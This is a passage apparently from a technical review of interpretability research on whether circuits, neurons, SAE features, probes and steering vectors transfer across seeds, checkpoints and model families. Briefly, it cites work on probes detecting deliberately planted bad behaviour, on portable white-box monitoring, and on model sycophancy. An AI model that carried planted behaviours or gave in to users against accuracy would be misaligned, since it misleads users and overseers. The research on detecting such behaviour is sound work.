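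The heads changed more than the neurons. None of the eleven models had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 accounted for most of the behavior early on, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important.

Yao and colleagues also traced which head carried each neuron's effect on the verb. They changed a neuron's activity and measured the effect, then did the same while holding one head's input from that neuron fixed. Any effect that disappeared must have gone through that head. Neurons that had affected the verb through layer 15 gradually came to affect it through the head in layer 13. As a result, much of the same information about the subject reached the verb through a different head.

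In the fully trained Pythia-1B, a circuit of 18 neurons and this one head was 78% necessary and 83% sufficient on the original type of sentence, and 73% and 82% on sentences from Wikipedia. The circuit was built partly by hand and only for this model, so it isn't clear whether the other seeds have circuits as compact.

### One task in six runs

Changes within a run suggest that separate runs could end up with different heads, and Xu found that they did in a small transformer with 8 layers of 16 heads. Xu trained it with six seeds on simple stories, some of which mentioned a secret code and later asked for it. All six models learned to give the code, but the leading heads differed in each. In one run they were four heads in the first layer, and in the other five runs they were spread over the last three layers.

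Ablations supported this for the run that used the first layer. Removing the four heads it relied on in that layer lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from the same layer changed nothing. A second run relied on heads in the last two layers, and removing those heads from the first run's model also had almost no effect.

In the reverse test, removing the second run's own leading heads lowered its accuracy from 53% to 27%, and removing the four first-layer heads that mattered in the other run lowered it to 25%. Xu concludes that both runs use these four heads. That would be quite a coincidence, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. The control removed heads from the last two layers, so it can't rule out that removing almost any four first-layer heads would have done similar damage.

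### Ten runs of Pythia-160M

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, made a more exact comparison, using the ten public runs of Pythia-160M. (They are not the He and colleagues who studied modular addition.) For IOI they used pairs of sentences that differ only in the repeated name:

- "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary"
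- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John"

They ran a model on the first sentence but replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last position with their outputs on the second. The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers "John". The success rate $\mu_S$ is the share of 1,000 such pairs on which the set $S$ succeeds, and the circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate is above a threshold $\tau$:

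$$M_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : \mu_S > \tau\,\}$$

They tested all 144 heads individually in every run, and all 10,296 pairs in the four runs where their search found no sufficient pair. Their results for one and two heads therefore don't depend on a search algorithm, which is an advantage because repeated searches of one model can disagree. Chen and colleagues found that even ACDC, which most researchers regard as largely deterministic, returned substantially different circuits when they changed only the order in which it visited the heads in each layer.

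The table shows the ten runs at the end of training, with a threshold of 0.9.

| Run | IOI accuracy | Success rate of best single head | Heads needed for IOI | Heads needed for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1 | 2 |
| Seed 8 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 1 | 3 |
| Seed 9 | 96.0% | 88.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 1 | 98.1% | 86.5% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 7 | 98.5% | 67.3% | 2 | 4 |
| Seed 6 | 98.9% | 61.4% | 2 | 2 |
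| Seed 3 | 90.6% | 75.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 4 | 98.6% | 27.7% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 5 | 98.4% | 23.6% | 3 | 2 |
| Original | 97.0% | 28.9% | 5 | 4 |

One head is enough for IOI in two runs, while four runs need two heads and three runs need three heads. In the original run, the smallest sufficient set the search found has five heads. No single head or pair is enough in that run, but the search may have missed a sufficient set of three or four.

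Accuracy does not predict these numbers well. Seeds 2 and 5 differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy, but one head is almost always enough in seed 2, while the best head in seed 5 works on fewer than a quarter of the sentences. The number of heads needed for IOI does not predict the number needed for agreement well either.

Circuits measured this way are much smaller than the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small. They leave out everything before the last position, including the detection of the repeated name, and can also leave out heads that take part at the last position. In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set consists of three S-inhibition heads and no name movers. Both names occur in both sentences, so changing the signal about which name to avoid is enough to make the name movers copy the other one.

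The ten runs could therefore all follow the three steps that Tigges and colleagues described, with the signal concentrated in one head in some runs and spread over several in others. But He and colleagues did not test this. Their results do show that a single head does not carry the answer in every run of Pythia-160M.

By contrast, no set of fewer than 12 heads was enough to redirect induction in any of the ten runs, although Xu found that three to six induction heads are necessary. The two findings are compatible, because removing a few heads can break a process that many heads share, even if those few can't redirect it by themselves.

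### Why circuit size jumps

Part of the variation in circuit size comes from the threshold. The best head in seed 9 succeeds on 88.9% of the sentences, so that run's circuit has two heads at a threshold of 0.9 but would have one at 0.85. The circuit in seed 1 would also have one head at 0.85, which would raise the number of runs with a one-head circuit from two to four out of ten.

The same thing can happen during training. He et al. measured the success rate of the best pair of heads in a retrained version of GPT-2 small at five checkpoints in the second half of its training, using a threshold of 0.95.

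| Training step | Success rate of best pair | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 95.8% | 2 |
| 250,000 | 93.7% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 94.4% | 3 |
| 350,000 | 94.0% | 3 |
| 400,000 | 96.3% | 2 |

The success rate never changed by more than three percentage points, but the circuit seemed to gain a head and then lose it. A report that gave only the circuit size would make it look as if the circuit had reorganized.

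Other changes during training were much larger. In the original run of Pythia-160M, IOI accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The circuit size changed twelve times between successive checkpoints and went from one head to five.

He and colleagues also compared successive checkpoints of the ten runs on four tasks, keeping the 161 comparisons in which accuracy differed by less than two points. With a threshold of 0.9, the smallest sufficient set changed in 83 of them and its size changed in 66. The head with the largest average effect changed in 21. The stability of this head is compatible with the turnover found by Yao and colleagues, who compared the beginning of training with its end, because several small changes can add up over that time.

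Sometimes the same components keep doing the work when the training data changes. Xu examined a model with GPT-2's architecture that its developer had trained on one collection of web text and then on another. The same five heads passed the cutoff for induction heads before the switch and 8,000 steps after it. This was a mild test because both collections consist of English web pages.

### GPT-2 small and five retrained versions

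Researchers at Stanford trained GPT-2 small's architecture five times with different seeds. Their models let us check what happens in a new run to the best-known circuit, the one for indirect object identification (IOI). He et al. tested these models and OpenAI's original on 2,048 pairs of IOI sentences. In the table, "8.6" means head 6 in layer 8.

| Model | Accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Smallest sufficient set, threshold 0.9 |
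|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 8.7, 9.0 |

The behavior requires three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the five retrained models. In each retrained model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs is enough. The retrained models are more alike than the ten Pythia runs, since each sufficient pair has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. As expected, the head numbers follow no pattern.

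The difference between GPT-2 small and the five Stanford models may not come from the seed, because the Stanford models were trained on a different dataset and scale their attention scores differently. The agreement among the five depends on the threshold. At 0.95, three of them still need two heads, the other two need three, and GPT-2 small needs four.

### How much evidence a circuit size needs

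He and colleagues could calculate these success rates exactly because they ran every intervention on a fixed list of sentences. Researchers more often estimate a circuit's success rate from a small sample of sentences, which is unreliable when the true rate is near a threshold. For example, a set of components with a true success rate of 89.5% will score above 90% on more than a third of random samples of 100 sentences. A researcher who tests many sets and reports the best result is even more likely to report a lucky one.

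In the six GPT-2 models, He and colleagues considered claims that were false by half a percentage point, such as that a set succeeds more than 90% of the time when the true rate is 89.5%. Estimates from 100 sentences supported such claims 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 sentences still did so 16% of the time. For the Pythia runs, they tested 855 false claims that one head fewer would be enough. The success rates from their own search, based on 256 pairs, supported 151 of them.

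Their alternative is a statistical certificate, which works like a series of bets. Suppose we want to show that a set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time. We start with $1, draw a random pair of sentences and run the intervention. If it succeeds, we multiply our money by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. If it fails, we multiply it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, our money stays the same on average:

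$$0.9 \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.05}{0.10} = 0.95 + 0.05 = 1$$

If the true rate is lower, we lose money on average. Either way, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long we play. So if we reach $20, we can claim that the set succeeds more than 90% of the time, with at most a 5% risk of making this claim when it is false. Getting 56 successes in a row would be enough. We can check our money after every trial and stop as soon as it reaches $20, whereas stopping an ordinary significance test when the result looks good would invalidate it.

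These stakes suit a set that succeeds about 95% of the time, but they are too high for one that succeeds 91% of the time. The actual certificate therefore splits the money among bets with different stakes and among all the candidate sets. It doesn't have to measure every set accurately, because a claim such as "some set of at most two heads is enough" is true if even one set works.

The number of trials depends mostly on how far the set's true success rate $\mu$ is above the threshold. For a threshold of 0.9 and a 5% risk of error, He and colleagues prove that any valid certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs an average of at least

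$$\frac{\ln 20}{\mu \ln\frac{\mu}{0.9} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{0.1}}$$

trials. Near the threshold, halving the distance to it roughly quadruples this number. For the best pair in seed 81, which succeeds 97.5% of the time, the minimum is about 70 trials. For the three heads in GPT-2 small, which succeed 90.5% of the time, it is about 19,000. The certificates actually took a median of 391 and 93,916 trials, partly because they also had to find out which of many candidate sets works.

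The certificates made far fewer errors than the simple estimates. No certificate was false in 3,600 tests on the GPT-2 models, and 163 were false in 171,000 tests on the Pythia runs. But a certificate applies only to the kind of sentence the researchers sampled, which for IOI means sentences built from twelve templates. It also doesn't show that the set is the only one that works. To establish the exact circuit size, researchers must also rule out every smaller set, which takes many more trials.

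He and colleagues did this for several chat models, without a complete list of results to check against. One task was to name a country's capital, which three Qwen2.5 models did with at least 99.9% accuracy. The certified circuit size was three heads in the model with 0.5 billion weights, two in the 1.5-billion model, and three in the 3-billion model. So the number of heads that is enough for a task does not always grow with model size, although the circuits that Tigges and colleagues found tended to have more components in larger models.

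### Which claims carried over

Claims about roles and timing carried over best. Every Pythia size that Tigges and colleagues tested had name movers and S-inhibition heads, and previous-token heads formed at about the same step in all 36 of Trott's runs. This is partly because such claims are easier to satisfy. A researcher can search hundreds of heads for any that fit a role, but can confirm a claim about layer 9 only in layer 9. A model can also have the right types of head but rely mainly on something else. Tigges and colleagues' percentages guard against this, but nobody has yet reported them for the ten seeds of Pythia-160M.

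A head's index in one run doesn't identify the head with the same role in another, and even within one run a head may later lose its role. Layers were more consistent when the training recipe stayed the same, as in the five retrained GPT-2 models, but Xu's six runs also shared a recipe, and their heads ranged from the first layer to the last. The number of heads varied with the run, the model size and the threshold for counting them. The success rate of the best single head doesn't depend on that threshold, and researchers can report its range over several runs, which was 24% to 99% for IOI in Pythia-160M.

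## Whether features and directions carry over to other models

Two models can rely on different attention heads for a task and still represent the same properties of the text. Both might have a neuron that responds to commas, or a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A tool that detects such a property in one model might then work in the other.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

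Gurnee and colleagues looked for recurring neurons in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, using five runs of each with different random seeds. They recorded the activity of every MLP neuron over 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one run, they found the neuron in each of the other four runs whose activity correlated most strongly with that neuron's activity.

GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 MLP neurons, so even a neuron with no real counterpart will correlate somewhat with its best match. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the search using random mixtures of each layer's neurons. The mixtures carry roughly the same information as the layer but ignore how it is divided among neurons. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

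$$\varrho_i = \text{average over the other runs of } \Big(\max_j \rho(i, \text{neuron}_j) - \max_j \rho(i, \text{mixture}_j)\Big)$$

and they called a neuron universal if this was above 0.5. Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 Medium passed, or 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The threshold is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, but neurons with a close match in one run usually had close matches in all of them.

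Most of the universal neurons have a clear function. The most common kind responds to a single word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters each have a neuron that responds most to that letter on its own. Other neurons respond to a comma in the previous token, to plurals, or to places in Canada. In later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a group of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050.

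Some patterns recur even though most individual neurons do not. In all five runs of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that raise the probability of a group of tokens become more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that lower it outnumber them just before the end.

The low percentages also don't show that the runs have few features in common, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a neuron in one run responds to commas and French text, while its best match in another run responds to commas and dates. If these three features are independent and affect the neurons equally, the correlation is 0.5. Subtracting the baseline takes it below the threshold, so the pair fails the test even though both runs represent commas. The neurons' activity is consistent with this explanation. Universal neurons are usually silent and occasionally very active, as a detector for one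 thing would be. The activity of the others roughly follows a bell curve, as a sum of many signals would.

### Matching SAE features between models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate the signals that neurons mix. *Towards Universality* (2024) applies the same matching method to SAE features in a Pythia model and a Mamba model. For each Pythia feature, it finds the highest correlation with any Mamba feature over a million tokens.

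Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, also asked whether matched features have similar positions relative to each other. After pairing features by correlation, they discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs that shared a feature with another pair. About 20% of the pairs usually remained.

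The researchers compared the directions of the remaining features with two measures. SVCCA finds combinations of one model's coordinates that correlate with combinations of the other's, and averages the best correlations. The score can be high even if one model's space is a rotated or stretched version of the other's. RSA is stricter because it correlates the distances between features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at random. The RSA score was only 0.195, compared with less than 0.001 for random pairing. The two models therefore arrange these features in related ways, but the distances between features agree only loosely.

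The random baseline shows that the pairing matters, but it doesn't test the 80% of pairs that the filters removed. Those features may be specific to one model, or they may be missing from the other SAE by chance, which often happens even with two SAEs trained on the same model.

Results also varied by subject. Features for emotions scored 0.83 between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. Features for countries scored 0.39 between the first and second generations of Gemma 2B, compared with 0.17 for random pairings, a difference that could be due to chance.

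Training one SAE for several models avoids some of these accidents. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four models with about a billion weights each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same list of features. The shared SAE explained 80% of the variance in the models' activity on average, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. The activity of its features correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as the activity of features from separate SAEs that were matched after training.

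Part of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards features chosen for one model if they also help reconstruct the others. Ognev and colleagues conclude only that these four models can share a dictionary. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), a shared SAE also worked on OLMo, a model it wasn't trained on. It left 10.6% of the variance unexplained in OLMo and 13% to 15% in the four models it was trained on. OLMo did need its own adapter to translate its activity into the shared space, and these figures exclude any information lost in that step.

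### Fitting a rotation

If two models represent the same information in differently oriented spaces, a single rotation should line them up. Researchers usually find it with a method called orthogonal Procrustes:

1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations, one row per token, in matrices $A$ and $B$.
2. Subtract each model's average activation.
3. Find the rotation $R$ that makes $\lVert BR - A \rVert_F$, the overall distance between the two sets of vectors, as small as possible. If $B^\top A = U \Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, the answer is $R = UV^\top$.
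4. Multiply new activations from the second model by $R$, then apply the first model's SAE or other tool to them.

*When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that if two models give similar dot products for the same pairs of inputs, some rotation or reflection brings their vectors close together. Rotations and reflections keep all lengths and angles the same, so they can't make two models look alike if the models arrange their vectors differently. A general linear map can stretch and squash the vectors, so a good fit is less informative.

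The method needs paired data from both models, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) adds that the two spaces must have the same number of dimensions. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) avoids the second requirement with a version that handles models of different widths and uses only the directions that appear in the sample text.

### One SAE on nine seeds

McCann tested rotation on nine seeds of Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions, and on tiny transformers trained to track nested brackets. McCann trained an SAE on one seed, applied it to others, and measured the share of variance it explained. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation, and a negative score is worse.

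| SAE moved between | No adjustment | After one rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket networks with different seeds | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-70M with different seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70M run | −0.86 | 0.73 |

The third row covers only one layer of one run, but it suggests that an SAE can stop working on later checkpoints of the model it was trained on.

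One check on McCann's claim that the seeds differ by a random rotation uses the distance between the fitted rotation and the identity matrix $I$, which leaves everything in place. In $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\text{tr}(R)$$

The trace of a random rotation is usually within 1 or 2 of zero, so for $d = 512$ the distance should be close to $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. The measured average was 31.99. This match does not by itself show that the rotations are random, because any rotation with a trace near zero would give a distance near 32, including one that turns every direction by exactly 90 degrees. McCann also compared the full set of rotation angles with those of random rotations and found no detectable difference.

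The recovery in explained variance doesn't prove that the features carried over, because in the bracket networks the SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A high score after rotation could mean little more than that the two models' activations have similar means and covariances.

A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. For Pythia-70M, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in two seeds from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. After rotation, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, so many features still behaved differently in the two seeds.

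The networks' components matched less well than these results might suggest. In bracket networks that shared their input and output weights, McCann aligned the seeds as closely as possible and used one network to predict how much damage removing each component would do in another. The predictions correlated with the actual damage at only 0.52 to 0.69.

A rotation can also leave a large error without doing much harm. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) aligned models trained separately on different languages with a rotation. At one layer, the remaining error was 79% to 93% as large as the target model's activity, but most of it lay in directions that the target hardly used. More flexible maps were no better than the rotation at retrieving matching text.

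### Why the directions already matched

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the idea that seeds differ by a random rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed of Pythia-70M and compared their decoder directions without rotating them first. In the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart in another seed with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93.

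Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{512} = 0.044$, positive or negative. A random direction's best match in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 4,096 features would have a cosine of about 0.16. If the seeds' spaces differ by a random rotation, their feature directions should differ by the same rotation, and the best matches should have cosines near 0.16 rather than 0.92.

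An SAE's decoder has to write in the space of the model it reconstructs. If the direction for "plural" in one model is rotated in another, the second SAE's decoder has to write the rotated direction. This conflicts with McCann's explanation that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated spaces. A dictionary that covered the space densely enough would look the same after a rotation, but 4,096 directions are far too few to do that in 512 dimensions.

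A plausible explanation is that all the SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoders changed little during training. Paulo and Belrose raised a similar concern about the SAEs for Gemma 2. McCann does not report how the SAEs were initialized, so the puzzle remains unresolved. Researchers could test this explanation by training the SAEs from different random weights and comparing their directions before and after applying $R$. If the rotation account is right, the cosines should be low before applying $R$ and higher after.

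The transfer results in the table don't depend on this, because each uses only one SAE. But the high cosines shouldn't count as evidence that the seeds learned the same features.

### Probes that transfer without adjustment

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. Researchers often evaluate it by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random example with the property higher than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

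A probe is most likely to transfer without adjustment when one model was developed from the other, because the two then start with the same coordinates. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two models derived from each base, the developer's own chat model and a model fine-tuned on the output of a stronger reasoning model.

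The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the successor models, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, from starting values of 0.88 to 0.93. This is partly because a probe keeps most of the separation between safe and unsafe requests after a 30-degree turn. It would keep $\cos 30° = 87\%$ if the two kinds of request formed equal round clouds. In the reasoning models, where the direction turned by 30 to 35 degrees, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a request starts with "How", mostly turned by similar amounts.

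Sensitivity to alarming words may account for some of the transfer. On a second set of requests, the original probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, while a classifier that used only the text scored 0.64. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

SAEs can also keep working after a model is fine-tuned. Tsatsos cites an experiment in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version. The same experiment failed for Gemma 2B, so a shared base model doesn't guarantee transfer. But it does seem to help. In another study Tsatsos cites, directions for detecting deliberately planted bad behavior worked across models built from the same base model but not across different base models.

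### Probes that transfer through a fitted map

For models without a common ancestor, researchers first have to fit a map between the models' activations. This requires recording the second model's activations on some text, but nobody has to label the text. Alpman and Altun used 600 ordinary sentences to fit rotations between six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. They built each probe by subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other. The table gives results for the four Qwen and Gemma models.

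| Test | Model's own probe | Probe from another model |
|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf (conversations) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| TruthfulQA (true statements) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy (model gives in to the user) | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The first four tests concern properties of the text, which are the same for every model, whereas sycophancy concerns the model's own behavior. The models often gave in on different prompts, and this accounted for nearly all of the drop on prompts where the user pushed against the model's answer. A probe from one model may correctly detect what makes that model give in and still mispredict another model. Over the full set of prompts, however, Alpman and Altun attribute 69% of the drop to the direction itself transferring badly.

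Two models can pass these tests without using the same direction. On MATH-500, the rotated probe and the target model's own probe had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13, yet the rotated probe kept about 95% of the performance above chance. Many directions can contain usable information about a property.

More flexible maps fit the sample sentences better than a rotation did, but they transferred probes less well, with a typical AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 compared with 0.88 for the rotation. These maps reduce overall error by shrinking directions in which ordinary sentences vary little, and the probes partly depend on those directions. A good fit on neutral text is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular probe will transfer.

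Transferring a probe saves a useful but modest amount of labeling. Alpman and Altun found that their transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on 4 to 57 labeled examples from the target model, depending on the test. They recommend retraining the probe whenever the original labeled texts are still available.

Another method describes each activation by its similarity to the model's activations on a fixed set of reference texts, which avoids fitting a rotation. Bakker and Louizos used it in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) to predict whether a model's partly written solution to a math problem would turn out to be correct. Probes transferred from other models had an AUROC of 0.78, about 0.04 below the target model's own probe. But on TruthfulQA, every probe they transferred to Llama 3.2 3B performed near chance. Llama's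 own probe worked well, so the information was in the model.

Probes can also transfer when an SAE doesn't. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fitted a linear map with an offset between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. A probe transferred from the smaller model to the larger one was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model, but transferred SAEs needed further training.

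### Steering vectors

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it does. McCann made three steering vectors in one seed of Pythia-70M, including one for positive versus negative sentiment, and applied them unchanged to other seeds. They changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. McCann calls this an inverted effect, but the measure captures only the size of a change, not whether it went the intended way. McCann recommends rotating the vectors first but did not test this, so the claim that one rotation is enough to transfer steering between seeds is still only a prediction.

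The evidence is better for models of different sizes. The model-stitching study took vectors that change the language of a reply in Gemma 2 2B and moved them to Gemma 2 9B. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version, using a map built from the vectors that each model uses to score possible next tokens. In most cases, the transferred vectors had effects similar to those of the originals.

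Across model families, steering seems to transfer less well than probing. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using linear maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. A steering vector $\delta_A$ is a movement in model A's space, so they carried it forward with the map from A to B. A probe $w_A$ expects activations from A, so they first translated B's activations back into A's space, which amounts to giving B a new probe:

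$$\delta_B = M_{A \to B}\, \delta_A \qquad w_B = M_{B \to A}^\top\, w_A$$

If the map is a rotation, the two formulas give the same result, but for general linear maps they don't.

For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. The transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, with the same side effects on unrelated text. Steering kept a smaller share than probing in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which could explain part of the loss.

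The gap is plausible because a steering vector has to be a direction that later layers respond to, while a probe only needs one that varies with the property. Even within a single model, steering with the best truthfulness probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. A direction that detects a property in a new model may therefore be of little use for controlling it there.

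## What stays constant across models, and how to test for it

Probes and steering vectors start as directions in one model's activation space, which is partly why they transfer imperfectly. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, argues that researchers should instead explain networks by their invariants, the quantities that stay the same across implementations. Circuits and sparse features can be very precise, but another model may do the same task without them.

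### The analogy with eigenvalues

A matrix stretches some directions without turning them, and its eigenvalues are the amounts of stretch. These two matrices describe the same transformation in different coordinates:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

All four entries differ, but both matrices have the eigenvalues 2 and 3. Unlike a claim about the top-left entry, a claim about the eigenvalues doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

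Engineers have an exact theory of what stays constant across linear systems with the same behavior. A part of a system's internal state matters only if the inputs can affect it and it can affect the outputs. Removing everything else leaves the smallest system with the same behavior, and any two of these smallest systems are identical up to a change of coordinates. No such theorem covers transformers, so Schiffman looks for the parts that matter by experiment and calls them the algorithmic core.

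By the theorem, any two linear systems with the same behavior have the same core, so we learn nothing new from finding that their cores match. But transformers are not linear, and two of them can behave alike while computing different intermediate results, as the sorting and counting networks did. Matching cores are therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism when they come from the middle of a computation than from near the output.

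Models that behave the same way don't need to have entirely matching representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) specifies that both models must preserve the variable the task tests, but can differ in what else they keep. So it is unsurprising if two models that handle subject-verb agreement both represent whether the subject is plural.

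### Extracting a core

Schiffman's method has six steps:

1. Run the model on $N$ inputs, record its activations at one layer, and subtract their average. This gives a matrix $H$ with one row per input.
2. For each input, calculate how much a small change in each coordinate would change the output of interest, such as a logit difference. Stack these gradients in a matrix $J$.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition $HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$, which ranks directions by how active and how relevant they are together.
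4. Keep the leading $r$ columns of $U$. The core is the space spanned by $H^\top U_r$, and $P$ is the projection onto it.
5. Replace each activation $h$ with $Ph$ to test whether the core is sufficient, then with $h - Ph$ to test whether it is necessary.
6. Express the activations in core coordinates $z$ and fit a linear operator $A$ that predicts how they change, such as $z_{t+1} \approx A z_t$ from one token to the next.

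Suppose one direction varies by 10 units between inputs but has no effect on the output. A second would change the output by 10 per unit but never varies. A third varies by 2 units and changes the output by 3 per unit. Multiplying each direction's variation by its effect per unit gives 0, 0 and 6, so only the third belongs in the core. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by variation alone, so it would rank the first highest.

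The two tests apply to the core as a whole. They don't show that each of its dimensions is necessary, or that the rest of the activations contain no information about the task.

### A four-token sequence

Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds to predict sequences built from four tokens. At each step, the sequence repeats its current token with 75% probability and otherwise moves to the next token in a fixed cycle. The core took up 3 of each network's 64 dimensions. With only the core, accuracy stayed at 74.8%, about the best possible, and without it accuracy fell to about 25%, which is chance.

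The three cores were nearly orthogonal, at angles of 76 to 89 degrees to each other. This is normal for separately trained networks, which have no shared coordinates. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by 3/64, or about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cores overlapped by about 0.03. After the best linear change of coordinates, the cores matched closely, with canonical correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93 to 0.96. The fitted operators also had eigenvalues close to $0.75 \pm 0.25i$ and 0.5, which are the eigenvalues of the table of probabilities that generated the sequences, excluding the eigenvalue of 1 that every such table has.

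Almost any network that solved this task would give these eigenvalues. Let $c_1$ to $c_4$ be the core's average positions for the four tokens. After token 1, the next token is again 1 with a probability of 75% and 2 with a probability of 25%, so the fitted operator must satisfy

$$A c_1 = 0.75\, c_1 + 0.25\, c_2$$

and similarly for the others. These equations determine the eigenvalues whatever the four positions are, as long as they don't all lie in one plane. A network that gave each token an arbitrary vector would pass. The operator describes how the tokens follow each other in the data, since the network receives each new token as input and doesn't compute it from the previous state.

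Controls on twelve networks show that Schiffman's method finds the right subspace. Random three-dimensional subspaces had first and second correlations of 0.89 and 0.65 across networks, so high values for those two are weak evidence. The third correlation was 0.95 for the cores, compared with 0.16 for random subspaces and 0.45 for cores from untrained networks. However, PCA found the same subspace, so this task doesn't show that the more complicated method is needed.

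### Modular addition

For addition modulo 53, Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on half of the 2,809 possible sums. Such networks often memorize the training sums first and get the other sums right only much later, a delayed jump called grokking. All three made the jump within 800 passes through the training sums. Before the jump, the extracted core was neither sufficient nor necessary.

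Schiffman averaged the core's activity over all sums with the same answer and fitted an operator that maps each answer's average to the next answer's. The operator consisted mostly of rotations by multiples of 1/53 of a turn, as we would expect if the network places its answers on circles.

The size of the core changed even within one run. At epoch 2,000, Schiffman could preserve the accuracy by keeping only ten dimensions, but had to remove 18 to destroy it. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and as training continued, the networks spread the same computation over more circles. Late in training, the measured core sometimes had more than 53 dimensions. When Schiffman turned weight decay off at epoch 900, the core didn't grow, so such a network may be easiest to interpret shortly after it groks.

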